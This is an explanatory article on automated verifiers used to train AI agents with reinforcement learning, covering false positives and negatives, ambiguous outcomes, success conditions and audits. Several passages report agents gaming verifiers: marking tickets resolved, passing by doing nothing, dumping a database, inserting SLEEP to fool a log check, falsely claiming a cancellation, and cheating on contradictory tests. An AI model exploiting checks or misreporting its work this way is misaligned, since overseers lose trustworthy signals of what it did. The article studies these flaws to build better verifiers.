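# Adjudicating ambiguous task outcomes when agents are trained against automated verifiers

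## What a verifier decides and how an outcome can be unclear

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools. It runs commands, clicks through web pages or calls the functions of a company's database, and sees the result of each step before choosing the next. Developers train agents largely by trial and error. The agent attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed. Sometimes the check is wrong, has too little information to judge the attempt, or tests for something the task didn't specify. Whoever runs the training must then decide how to count the attempt, and the agent learns from that decision even if it is a bad one.

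The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, the term came from the Tülu 3 training recipe, and the DeepSeek-R1 model made the approach popular. It began with mathematics and code, where answers are comparatively easy to check. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, found it spreading to office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Their interviewees put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that about $2,400 is spent on computing for each task during training, so a task with a bad check can waste more money than the task itself cost.

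### From a verdict to a change in the agent

A training task has an instruction, an environment the agent can act in (such as a copy of a shop's database) and a verifier, the automatic check that scores the result. One complete attempt at the task is called an episode. The verifier usually marks an episode as pass or fail, and the training program turns that into a reward of 1 or 0.

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since the task may have been easy. The most common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, therefore runs a group of episodes on the same task and compares their rewards. Each episode gets an advantage:

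advantage = (reward of the episode − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight episodes pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A pass is 0.75 above the mean and a fail is 0.25 below it, so dividing by the standard deviation gives each pass an advantage of +1.73 and each fail −0.58. This standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Software that divides by one less than the group size gives +1.62 and −0.54. The update raises the probability of what the agent wrote and did in the two passing episodes and lowers it for the other six. The updated agent then attempts the next batch of tasks.

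Because the comparison is relative, one wrong verdict affects every episode in the group. Suppose one of the six episodes marked as failures had actually done the task. With correct verdicts, it and the other two successes would each have received +1.29. Instead it gets −0.58, and training pushes the agent away from behaviour that worked. The two recognised successes get too much credit, and the real failures are penalised too little.

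A group in which every episode passes, or every episode fails, has no differences to learn from. This happens often on hard tasks. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Explore More, Drift Less* that an agent with a 5% chance of success produces both passes and failures in only 34% of groups of eight episodes, and in 81% of groups of 32. They also show that a lone pass among n episodes gets an advantage of √(n−1), which is 2.65 in a group of eight. So if the agent never succeeds and the verifier passes one episode by mistake, all of the group's training signal comes from that mistake, and the mistaken episode is strongly reinforced.

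### Kinds of verifier and the errors they make

The simplest verifier is an answer matcher, which extracts the agent's final answer and compares it with a reference. Its errors typically occur when the two are written in different forms, such as "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal as numbers but don't match as strings.

For programming tasks, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code and check what it does. *Sandman* (2026) describes a system for training coding agents at production scale. In that system, the agent edits files in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a software project. When it stops, the trainer extracts the changes, applies them in a separate grading sandbox and runs the tests there.

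A state check tests the state of the environment after the agent has finished. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, is built around one. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the single goal state that a correct agent would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for required information, such as a refund amount.

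Where no such comparison is possible, developers use a model judge, a language model that reads the record of the episode and gives a verdict. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that writes criteria from the task alone, matches screenshots to each criterion, and then gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

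All four can err in two directions. Here is an imaginary verifier on 100 episodes, of which 20 did the task:

| | Verdict: pass | Verdict: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Episode did the task (20)** | 16 correct passes | 4 false negatives |
| **Episode did not do the task (80)** | 8 false positives | 72 correct fails |

The false-negative rate is the share of fails among the episodes that did the task, here 4 in 20, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of passes among the episodes that did not do the task, here 8 in 80, or 10%. Even with a false-positive rate of only 10%, a third of the passes in the table (8 of 24) went to episodes that had not done the task, because such episodes were so common.

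J, also known as Youden's index, is one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, which is 0.7 here. It equals the gap between the average reward of an episode that did the task (0.8) and that of one that did not (0.1). A perfect verifier has a J of 1. At 0 the verdict carries no information about success, and below 0 the verifier rewards failures more than successes on average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives from the sign of J whether training improves the agent. A useless verifier can still have high accuracy. One that rejected all 100 episodes would be right 80 times but have a J of 0.

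Filling in such a table requires an oracle, a trusted judgement of whether the agent really did the task, which is too resource-intensive to use on every episode. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call their oracle hypothetical in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, and for their experiments they chose arithmetic problems, where the oracle's judgement can be computed. The table also assumes that every episode belongs in one of its two rows, but in practice some fit neither.

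### Four ways for an outcome to be unclear

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 episodes that benchmarks had scored as failures. They sorted them into genuine failures, evaluator errors, broken tasks and cases that stayed unclear from the evidence. These categories work for an audit, but "broken task" is too coarse for training because it covers an impossible instruction, an out-of-date reference answer and a crashed environment, which call for different action. For training, sorting unclear outcomes by what would resolve them is more useful.

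An invented task shows the differences. A customer of an online shop, played by a language model, tells the agent, "Cancel my order if it has not shipped." The agent can look up the order, cancel it and reply to the customer. The verifier is a state check. If the order is still in the warehouse, the goal state is a cancelled order. If it has shipped, the goal state is an unchanged order, and the agent should tell the customer why it was not cancelled.

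**The verdict can be wrong even when the facts are clear.** Suppose the order was in the warehouse and the agent cancelled it. The goal state includes a cancellation reason, "no longer needed", but the agent entered "ordered by mistake". The customer gave no reason. The records differ, so the verdict is fail, although anyone reading them can see that the agent did what the customer asked. The remedy is to repair the verifier, here by leaving the reason out of the comparison. *The Art of Tool Interface Design* (2025) lists τ-bench tasks with the same flaw and fixes them by adding the reason to the customer's script instead.

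The opposite error is just as easy to produce. If the order has shipped and the agent changes nothing but tells the customer that the cancellation went through, the database matches the goal state and the episode passes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their check, noting that an agent could violate the shop's policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm and still score 1.

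Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found that the verifier in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, had failed a correct answer in one case and passed an uncompleted task in another. In the first, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, the sum of $402 and $306, but failed because the verifier was searching for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In the second, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without starting either return. The database had not changed, and the agent passed because the check did not require a return.

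**The facts exist but the record does not show them.** Now suppose the agent works through the shop's website and a model judge sees only screenshots. The last one shows a click on "Cancel order" and a page still loading. The shop's database holds the answer, but any verdict from the screenshots would be a guess, so the remedy is to gather more evidence.

In one such case from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), an agent was supposed to turn on a computer's "Do Not Disturb" mode, and the verifier couldn't tell from the screenshots whether it had. The verifier then inspected the live desktop, found a notification that should not have been there, checked the system settings with a few commands and confirmed that the agent had failed.

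Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned this into a routine in *VeriCUA*. Their judge breaks a task into checks and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. The task fails if any check is violated and succeeds if all are satisfied. Otherwise the outcome is "uncertain", and a second model inspects the unresolved checks in the live environment. It helps to know what evidence would settle a check. For example, if every slide of a presentation needs notes, finding one slide without them is enough to establish failure. GPT-5.4, given only instructions, asked for a slide-by-slide comparison instead and never reached a verdict. Training the judge for this work raised its average agreement with the benchmarks' scripted checks, which served as the true outcome, from about 70% to 74% across three benchmarks. Roughly one verdict in four still disagreed with those checks.

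The evidence needed to judge an outcome can also be lost. Wang and colleagues note that replaying an episode may not reproduce its final state, and that inspecting the state can change it. In the system that *Sandman* describes, the trainer releases the sandboxes once the tests have run. Unless somebody saved the final state before then, it may be impossible to answer a question about the order that one database query could have settled earlier.

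**The task never said what counts as done.** This time the order's status is "processed". The warehouse has packed and labelled the parcel, but the courier won't collect it until six. The task does not say whether that counts as shipped, so the agent cancels the order in some episodes and declines to in others. The record is complete and the verifier works as designed. Re-grading, a second judgement by a stronger verifier or a person, cannot settle the outcome because the same facts fit either meaning of "shipped". Somebody has to choose a rule, for instance that an order has shipped once the courier scans it, and put it where the agent can read it.

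This is easy to confuse with a wrong answer key, but *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) clearly distinguishes the two. If the expected action contradicts the shop's policy under every reading, the key is wrong and needs correcting. If it follows one defensible reading among several, the policy needs tightening, or the verifier should accept more than one outcome. In one of Cao's examples, which is close to the invented task, the τ²-bench retail policy does not settle whether a customer can still cancel an order after modifying it. The gap doesn't affect agents, because the shop's software refuses the cancellation anyway. The version of the retail policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) would settle the question by its wording. It allows cancellation if an order's status "starts with 'pending'", so a modified order, whose status is "pending (item modified)", would qualify.

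Tasks that leave success undefined may be a more common problem than verifiers that make plain errors. For *Benchmark Factory* (2026), engineers reviewed 58 verdicts on coding tasks and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts were fails over details that the task description left out, and most of the arguable ones followed the same pattern. The sample is small, each task had one reviewer, and the line between "arguable" and "wrong" is a judgement call. But the result fits a more general warning in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) that a single correct label may not exist when the criteria are ambiguous or careful raters disagree on principle.

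**The environment failed before there was an outcome.** Finally, suppose the order-lookup tool returns a server error on every call, so the agent apologises and stops. The state check returns a fail because the order hasn't changed, but nobody can tell from this episode what the agent would have done with a working tool. Neither more evidence nor a better rule would settle that. The remedy is to rerun the episode or void it, which means excluding it from training so that it counts as neither a pass nor a fail.

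Such faults can be hard to spot from the rewards alone. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) traces a significant share of failed training runs for a coding agent to the environment rather than the learning algorithm. In the worst cases, a single sandbox fault left the agent with empty observations for about 40 steps. *iCoder-27B* (2026), on a model that writes hardware designs and graphics-processor code, explains that scoring such faults as zero is wrong because it penalises whole families of tasks and makes a broken server look like a lasting weakness of the model. Its training system therefore has a separate verdict, "unjudged", for a closed list of infrastructure faults, and any other failure still counts against the model.

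The narrow list makes sense because not every obstacle is a fault in the environment. An order that has already left the warehouse is part of the task, and the agent should find that out and tell the customer. A fault can also occur after the agent has acted. If the agent cancelled the order and the connection dropped only when the verifier tried to read the database, a second query will show the outcome. A rerun is worth trying only if the fault might go away. Dong and colleagues describe a task about a computer's battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery information to read. That task would fail whatever the agent did, until somebody changed the machine or withdrew the task.

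## Writing the success condition so that fewer outcomes are unclear

Most of the problems in the order-cancelling example arise because nobody decided before training when an order counts as shipped, whether the cancellation reason matters, or what the agent should tell a customer whose order it can't cancel. If the task's author doesn't write down the answers, the verifier's code will still determine them, usually by accident.

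The author first writes the success condition, which describes what counts as done, and then decides how to judge awkward cases and what evidence a pass requires. Next, the author tests the verifier on submissions whose correct verdict they already know, and checks that other people read the condition the same way.

### The end condition, its alternatives and the forbidden means

The end condition is the state that must hold when the agent stops. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, distinguishes this state from what the agent reports. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A check on the database can still give the wrong result if it reads the wrong field. Auriel W, in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, describes a support agent whose reward depends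 on a ticket changing from "open" to "resolved". The agent learns to click "resolve" whether or not the customer still has the problem.

A task often has more than one acceptable end state. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist from the known faults of agent benchmarks. For state checks, they advise listing every end state a successful agent could reach, comparing the records that should have stayed the same, and making the goal state complex enough that a trivial change can't produce it.

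An incomplete list of accepted outcomes produces false negatives. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one. The task's author decides whether that deserves a pass. If the airline would honour the loophole, the result belongs on the list. If not, the policy needs a rule against it.

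Because nobody can list every acceptable result on the open web, Rosset and colleagues judge by the user's main intent. They assume that someone who wants a restaurant table is flexible about the booking site, and that users will accept $5.95 rounded to $6 but not a warranty they never asked for. They also make some criteria conditional. If the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if there are none, they apply only the criterion that matches what the shop has in stock. The assumptions about users are guesses, and another team could reasonably treat a named booking site as a strict requirement, but either choice can work if it is written down.

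Model judges need particularly explicit criteria. Microsoft (2026) warns that a criterion like "uses the SDK correctly" (an SDK is a software library for developers) leaves the judge to decide what "correctly" means, and its understanding may have the same gaps as the agent's. But Rosset and colleagues found that when language models write scoring criteria, they often add requirements that were not in the task.

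A success condition also has to specify which methods are off limits. Anthropic advises against prescribing a sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes their designers didn't anticipate. But a verifier that checks only the end state passes a lot of bad conduct. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-scored the τ-bench successes of three models, using a model judge to look for broken policies, invented data, false claims about actions and ignored requests. Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation, depending on the model and domain. The team then read all 131 flagged airline cases and confirmed about 95% of them. The range somewhat overstates the problem, because a misquoted rule counts as much as a forbidden action.

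A workable compromise is to allow any method except a few listed ones, which turn a pass into a fail. The list has to fit the task. *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the report on iCoder-27B, describes a rule against handing computation to an existing software library. Some of the report's graphics-processor tasks require the model to write the whole computation itself, but others allow it to replace only a part. The rule rejected valid solutions that were genuinely faster when it was applied to every task, so the final version covers only tasks that prohibit such delegation.

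In evaluations, NIST, the US standards agency, counts an unintended solution as cheating even if the agent broke no written rule, because the score no longer measures what the evaluator meant to measure. That makes sense for interpreting a score. In training, though, it would penalize the agent for breaking a rule that wasn't in the task, so forbidden methods belong in the instructions as well as in the verifier.

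### No change, impossible tasks, questions and forbidden routes

Some tasks are supposed to end with nothing changed, like a request to cancel an order that has already shipped. The agent must still find out why it can't cancel the order and tell the customer, so the success condition should require both of these as well as an unchanged database. The task set also needs enough orders that can be cancelled and enough that can't. Anthropic found a similar need for balance with web search, where testing only the cases that call for a search can produce an agent that searches for almost everything.

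A task may be impossible by design or by mistake. When an agent meets an obstacle, Rosset and colleagues give two scores, one for how well the agent worked and one for whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall gets full marks for its work and a fail for the outcome. Separate scores help with diagnosis, but training on the outcome score alone would give an honest report that a product is sold out the same 0 as an invented purchase. If the task's author planned the obstacle, a correct report of it should pass.

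Agents need a way to report mistakes in a task. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for coding tasks to contradict the task descriptions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. In one experiment, agents could end the episode by submitting a fixed phrase that flagged the task for a human, and this sharply reduced cheating by OpenAI's models. A task writer who adds such an option must also decide how to score it. If every flag passed, giving up would be the easiest way to get a reward. One safe rule is to pass a flag only when the task has a confirmed fault.

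An episode normally continues after the agent asks the user a question, and the verifier should evaluate the state after the user answers. If nobody is there to answer, the task author has to decide whether an episode may end with a question. Allowing this is reasonable when the task lacks a fact that the agent cannot look up.

Cao and colleagues found that the simulated customer in τ-bench sometimes confirms an action and ends the conversation in the same message, before the agent can act. The episode then passes by accident if the database was supposed to stay unchanged.

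Success by a forbidden route should score no better than an honest failure. Yang and colleagues go further in their GPU tasks, where a detected exploit earns 0, less than any honest failure. A program that doesn't compile earns 0.05, and one that compiles but gives wrong results earns 0.2. A correct program earns 1 if it beats the reference speed by more than 5%, and 0.5 otherwise. Exploits score this low because training compares each attempt with the others in its group. If an exploit earned a reduced reward of 0.3 and the other attempts were honest failures earning 0.2, the exploit would still be above average, and training would reinforce it.

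### Why "nothing went wrong" is a bad pass rule

A pass should rest on positive evidence, meaning an observation that would be unlikely unless the agent had done the task. The absence of an error message is poor evidence because the check may have crashed, stopped early or never run.

Yang and colleagues had this problem with hardware designs. Their verifier runs each design in a simulator with a testbench, a program that sends inputs to the simulated circuit and checks its outputs. Some testbenches exited before finishing their checks, without printing a success or failure message. The verifier counted the absence of a failure message as success, so designs received full reward even though their checks hadn't finished.

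The repaired verifier gives a reward of 1 only if the testbench explicitly reports success. Anything else scores 0, except for the listed infrastructure faults, which the system treats as unjudged. Some tasks report the number of mismatches between the design's outputs and the correct ones. For these, the verifier requires zero mismatches and a positive number of samples, because a test that compared nothing would also report zero mismatches.

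τ-bench shows the same error with a customer-service agent. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o managed. In those tasks, the customer asks for something that policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the verifier checks only that the database is unchanged. The corresponding share of the retail tasks is 6%. In WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, they found that the model judge accepted an empty reply wherever the reference answer was "N/A".

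A verifier can require positive evidence and still accept evidence that doesn't show the task was completed. CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, includes an attack in which the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The verifier checked the database log for the pause command, SLEEP. But the command can appear in the log without running, so agents could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. According to Zhu and colleagues, this flaw inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

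When the correct result of a task is no change, the evidence of success has to come from what the agent read or wrote. One solution is to require the reply to include a fact that the agent can only get from the records. The verifier then has to check the whole reply rather than search it for the right string. In τ-bench, the answers to 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks were copied word for word from the database, and Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass these tasks by printing the entire database.

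Requiring positive evidence prevents some false positives but adds some false negatives, because an episode fails if the proof of a genuine success gets lost. This is usually a good trade, since without the rule an agent could pass in any episode by doing nothing, which takes no skill to discover.

### The cancelled order, written out

The customer's message stays as it was: "Cancel my order if it has not shipped." Everything else goes into the shop's policy, which the agent can read, and into the verifier.

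| Part | What the author writes |
|---|---|
| Policy | An order has shipped once the courier scans it. The agent must not cancel a shipped order and must tell the customer the date of the scan. |
| Pass, if there is no scan | The database shows the order as cancelled with one full refund, and the agent has told the customer so. |
| Pass, if there is a scan | The order is unchanged, and the agent has told the customer that it is still on its way and when the courier scanned it. |
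| Acceptable alternatives | Any cancellation reason and any wording. The agent may offer to arrange a return but may not start one unasked. |
| Forbidden means | Changing another order, editing the shipping status, refunding a shipped order, or telling the customer something that the database contradicts. Any of these is a fail. |
| Questions | If the customer has several open orders, the agent may ask which one they mean. The simulated customer answers, and the agent gets another turn after every answer. |
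| Obstacles | Handing the conversation to a human is a fail while the tools work. If the lookup tool is down, the episode is rerun or void. |
| Evidence | A copy of the database from the moment the agent stops, and the full conversation. Without both there is no pass. |

This settles what the agent should do with the packed parcel that was waiting for its courier. The parcel has not been scanned, so the agent should cancel. An agent that does nothing also fails, because it can't supply the scan date, and a guessed date will rarely be right. The verifier should accept the date in any common format and reject a reply that lists several dates. If the simulated courier can scan the parcel during the episode, the task author has to either specify when the parcel's scan status is judged or pause the simulation's clock.

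### Trying the verifier before training

Four submissions, all of which the author can write by hand, reveal many faults before any training run.

| Submission | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict exposes | In the order task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | A false negative on the expected solution, or a task that cannot be done | Looks up the unscanned order, cancels it and tells the customer |
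| Empty submission | Fail | A false positive from a pass rule that needs no work | Stops without looking anything up or replying |
| Correct but unusual solution | Pass | A false negative from a verifier tied to the author's own solution | Asks which order the customer means, then cancels it for the reason "ordered by mistake" |
| Near miss | Fail | A false positive from a check that is too coarse | Cancels the right order and a second one as well |

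The order task has two branches, so each kind of submission also needs a version for a shipped order. The empty submission matters most in that branch because the database is already in its goal state. A good near miss for the branch is an agent that leaves the database unchanged but tells the customer the cancellation went through.

A language model wrote the altered tests for *ImpossibleBench*, and some of its alterations didn't work. To find these, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered task's tests on the original correct patch (a set of code changes) and on an empty patch. Both should have failed, because the tasks were meant to be impossible. If the original patch passed, the new test didn't contradict the description, and if the empty patch passed, the tests didn't require any work. For tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, this check removed 8.8% of those with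 one changed expected value and 3.4% of those with an added contradictory test. The team had to skip the check for its other set of tasks, which came without standard solutions.

*Benchmark Factory* shows what a trial of a verifier can miss when it leaves out one of the four. Its verifier is a model judge that compares the agent's patch with the one that engineers actually merged. On 142 tasks, the judge passed the merged patch every time and never passed a patch that only added comments, a patch from another task or meaningless padding of the right size. Patches with only half of the merged change's files, a kind of near miss, passed in 8% to 28% of cases. But the perfect score on the merged patch means little, because the judge was comparing that patch with itself. The trial included no correct patches written in a different way, and the engineers' review showed that the judge unfairly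 failed such patches.

Handwritten submissions only cover what their author thought of, so a small pilot with real agents is worth running too. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for odd patterns in the results. Consistent failure on easy tasks may mean that they are impossible, and an agent that succeeds only on hard tasks has probably found a shortcut. In trial runs on CVE-Bench, agents always passed an attack that required making a web application contact a forbidden server, because they could contact the server directly. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which uses the same checklist, also reports that its pilot runs exposed shortcuts that the final rules block. According to Anthropic, when a strong model fails every one of many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard.

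### Two experts, and how strict the wording should be

Anthropic recommends writing every task so that two experts, working separately, would agree on whether an attempt passed. The experts should also be able to pass the task themselves. To test for agreement, the task's author can give two experts the success condition and the same few finished episodes, including the four trial submissions, and compare their verdicts before they talk to each other.

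This standard is hard to meet. Rosset and colleagues had at least two annotators judge each of 106 web episodes, after practising on ten others. The annotators agreed only moderately on whether the agent had succeeded, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Experts can disagree because one of them missed something, even when the condition is well worded. When the annotators saw the model judge's reasoning, they changed about 17% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, because the judge had pointed out a failure they had missed. Some may have just deferred to the judge. Even so, asking each expert which fact decided their verdict can help identify the cause of a disagreement. One of them may have overlooked something if they relied on different facts, but if they relied on the same fact and still disagree,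 the condition needs rewriting.

Agreement between experts also depends on the guidelines they share. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 episodes from AgentRewardBench, an earlier collection in which expert annotators had agreed 89% of the time. The annotators had marked all 30 as successes, but 8 were failures under Rosset and colleagues' guidelines. Two experts from the same team may likewise agree because they share an assumption that the agent has no way of knowing. The task author should therefore also compare each of the verifier's checks with the task text. Anthropic gives the example of a task that requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, while the tests check only one location.

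Spelling out every detail of a task makes agreement on the outcome easier, but it also makes the task less like a real request. The tasks in *Benchmark Factory* come from the titles and summaries of real code changes, which is partly why they leave out details the judge then looks for. If the author added every detail, the agent would practise following a full specification, which users rarely write. Auriel W similarly criticises tidy test data, arguing that a model that never sees typos or missing fields in training breaks when they appear in real use. Neither source measures how much an agent loses by training on strictly worded tasks.

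A task can have a clear verdict even if the request is loosely worded. In the order task, the customer never defines "shipped", but the agent can look up the definition in the policy. If no document defines the term, the simulated customer can have an answer ready in case the agent asks, or the verifier can accept every reasonable reading.

Task designers should avoid pairing a request that allows several readings with a verifier that accepts only one. A verifier that contradicts the request is even worse. Anthropic describes tasks in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked agents to reach a stated score but graded them on whether they exceeded it. Models that stopped at the target, as instructed, received worse grades than models that ignored it. Training on those tasks would have rewarded agents for disregarding their instructions.

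## Measuring how often a verifier is wrong

Handwritten trial submissions expose faults in a verifier, but they can't show how often those faults affect the episodes an agent produces. Measuring that requires an audit, which means rejudging a sample of episodes more carefully and counting how often the new verdicts disagree with the verifier's. The audit should yield both a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate, since J depends on both.

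### Planning an audit

The sample needs both passes and fails, because false positives occur only among the passes and false negatives only among the fails. *ANCHOR* (2026), on generating training data for desktop agents, describes an audit of passes alone. Annotators judged 100 episodes that a model verifier had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on 87 (95% interval 79.0 to 92.2). That result is useful if the accepted episodes will become training data, but it doesn't show how many good episodes the verifier rejected. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) saved time by having annotators review only episodes in which a model judge had flagged an error, so they could measure how many flags were right but not how many errors the judge had missed.

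Stratifying the sample means deciding in advance how many episodes to draw from each group, so that the sample includes enough of the rare verdicts. *MemGuard* (2026), on a memory system for agents, describes an audit of 800 episodes. The target for each benchmark and model was 40 passes, 32 fails and 28 episodes that the verifier had marked uncertain. Quotas change the mix of verdicts, so the auditor has to reweight the counts to match the real numbers of passes and fails before calculating any rates.

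Sampling many tasks is also better than sampling many episodes of the same task. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis by Xin in which verification failures within a group of eight episodes had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, so a task with one wrong verdict was likely to have others. By the usual formula for clustered samples, 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53), those eight episodes carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Part of the correlation may just reflect how hard each task was.

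At least two reviewers should label each episode without seeing the verifier's verdict or each other's labels. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one author reviewed 90 episodes with the automatic labels on screen and, for 67 of them, confirmed all the labels in one step. The reviewer's judgement of whether the final answer was correct matched the automatic label in 67 out of 67 cases, all of which came from these one-step confirmations.

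In Rosset and colleagues' study, annotators revised their verdicts after reading the judge's reasoning, and the judge's measured false-negative rate fell from 62% to 35% even though the judge had not changed. An auditor who collects only the revised labels can't tell whether annotators corrected their own mistakes or deferred to the judge. It makes sense to record a blind label before showing the reviewer the verifier's evidence, then record a second label and keep both.

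Reviewers also need an "unclear" option, or they will guess. They need a way to settle disagreements too. In the *MemGuard* audit, two annotators agreed on 724 of the 800 episodes (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82) and discussed the rest. A third reviewer can also break ties.

Pisupati and colleagues report that their annotators needed about 20 minutes per episode for customer-service tasks and 30 for data-analysis code, even though they only had to check errors that a judge had already pointed out. At that pace, two people who each review 150 passes and 150 fails would need 200 to 300 hours in total.

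A less laborious method is to run a second verifier and review only the episodes where the two disagree. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with VeriCUA (not the system of the same name by Wang and colleagues). Its verdicts differed from the benchmarks' official ones on 81 of 814 recorded episodes. A model from another family then judged those 81 without access to either verdict. Its judgment matched VeriCUA's on 51 and the benchmark's on 20, and was uncertain on 10.

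This is a good way to find wrong verdicts, but it can't give an error rate, because nobody examined the 733 episodes where the verifiers agreed or VeriCUA reached no decision. A measured error rate also depends heavily on the oracle's accuracy. In live tests on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, VeriCUA appeared to have a false-positive rate of 13.9%, or 28 wrong passes. The official check had wrongly failed about 18 of those episodes, and correcting those labels alone would bring the rate below 6%.

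### Re-judging 150 failed episodes

The July 2026 audit by Dong and colleagues follows most of this advice, with the large exception that all of its episodes were fails. The team used a fixed random seed to draw 158 episodes from the public records of five benchmarks, spreading them across benchmarks, agents and desktop applications. They used eight to calibrate the labelling guide and analysed the other 150.

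Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labelled every episode using the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning. They labelled each episode a genuine failure, a false negative, a broken task or "unclear", and gave a cause for each genuine failure. They agreed on these labels in 92.7% of episodes and disagreed on 11, but they often disagreed about causes. In total, 74 episodes had a disagreement of some kind.

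Two groups of people then labelled those 74 episodes and 30 more on which the models had agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. If the two groups agreed, their label was final; otherwise, the final label was the majority of the four labels from the groups and the models. No person reviewed the remaining 46 episodes, so any mistake both models made there is still in the results.

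Of the 150 fails, 122 were genuine, 16 were false negatives, 7 came from broken tasks and 5 remained unclear. Dong and colleagues count the false negatives and broken tasks as wrong verdicts, for a total of 23, or 15.3%. If the verdicts in all five unclear cases were also wrong, the share would be 18.7%.

They give a 95% Wilson interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. For a share p found in n episodes, with z = 1.96, the interval is

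(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Unlike the simpler textbook interval, this one still gives a reasonable range when a sample is small or contains no errors. The last column shows the range it gives for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | What its check examines | Fails audited | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Share wrong (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of a desktop computer | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% (9.8–29.4) |
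| WebArena | Answer text, page address, page content | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% (9.7–41.9) |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% (4.5–32.1) |
| AssistantBench | Answer from the open web against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% (9.7–41.9) |
| WorkArena | Records in office software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% (0–13.8) |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% (10.4–22.0) |

The ranges are too wide to rank the benchmarks with any confidence, but the causes of the wrong fails are more informative. WebArena and AssistantBench have the same share of wrong fails for different reasons. WebArena's text matching rejected acceptable answers, including one from an agent that had correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top ten posts. On AssistantBench, which uses live websites, agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that didn't work. In one episode,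 an agent looking for somewhere to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. A better answer matcher would help only with the first problem.

OSWorld's checks missed solutions that left the machine in a valid but unexpected state. WorkArena did best, probably because its tasks end in specific fields of specific records, which leaves less room for other correct answers.

The interval covers only sampling error, not differences in the reviewers' judgement, which were large here. On the 104 episodes that everyone labelled, Claude found 8 wrong verdicts, GPT-5.5 and one human group found 14 each, and the other human group found 21. These episodes included every case on which the models disagreed, so the spread would be narrower in an ordinary sample, but an audit with a single reviewer could easily have reported half or double the rate.

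The error count also depends on what evidence the auditor sees. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, the two models changed 12 and 13 of their verdicts, and the false negatives they found fell from 14 to 8 and from 10 to 6. An auditor with only text logs would have thought the benchmarks considerably more reliable.

### From wrong fails to a false-negative rate

The 16 false negatives in 150 fails mean that 10.7% of the fails were wrong. This differs from the false-negative rate, which is the share of successful episodes that the verifier failed. To calculate that rate, the auditor also needs to know how many episodes passed and how many of those passes were right.

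Suppose a verifier passes 600 of an agent's 1,000 runs and fails the other 400. If 10.7% of the fails are wrong, the verifier has rejected about 43 successes. If all 600 passes are right, the agent succeeded about 643 times, and the false-negative rate is 43/643, or 6.7%. Applying the audit's interval for wrong fails (6.7% to 16.6% of fails) gives a false-negative rate of about 4% to 10%.

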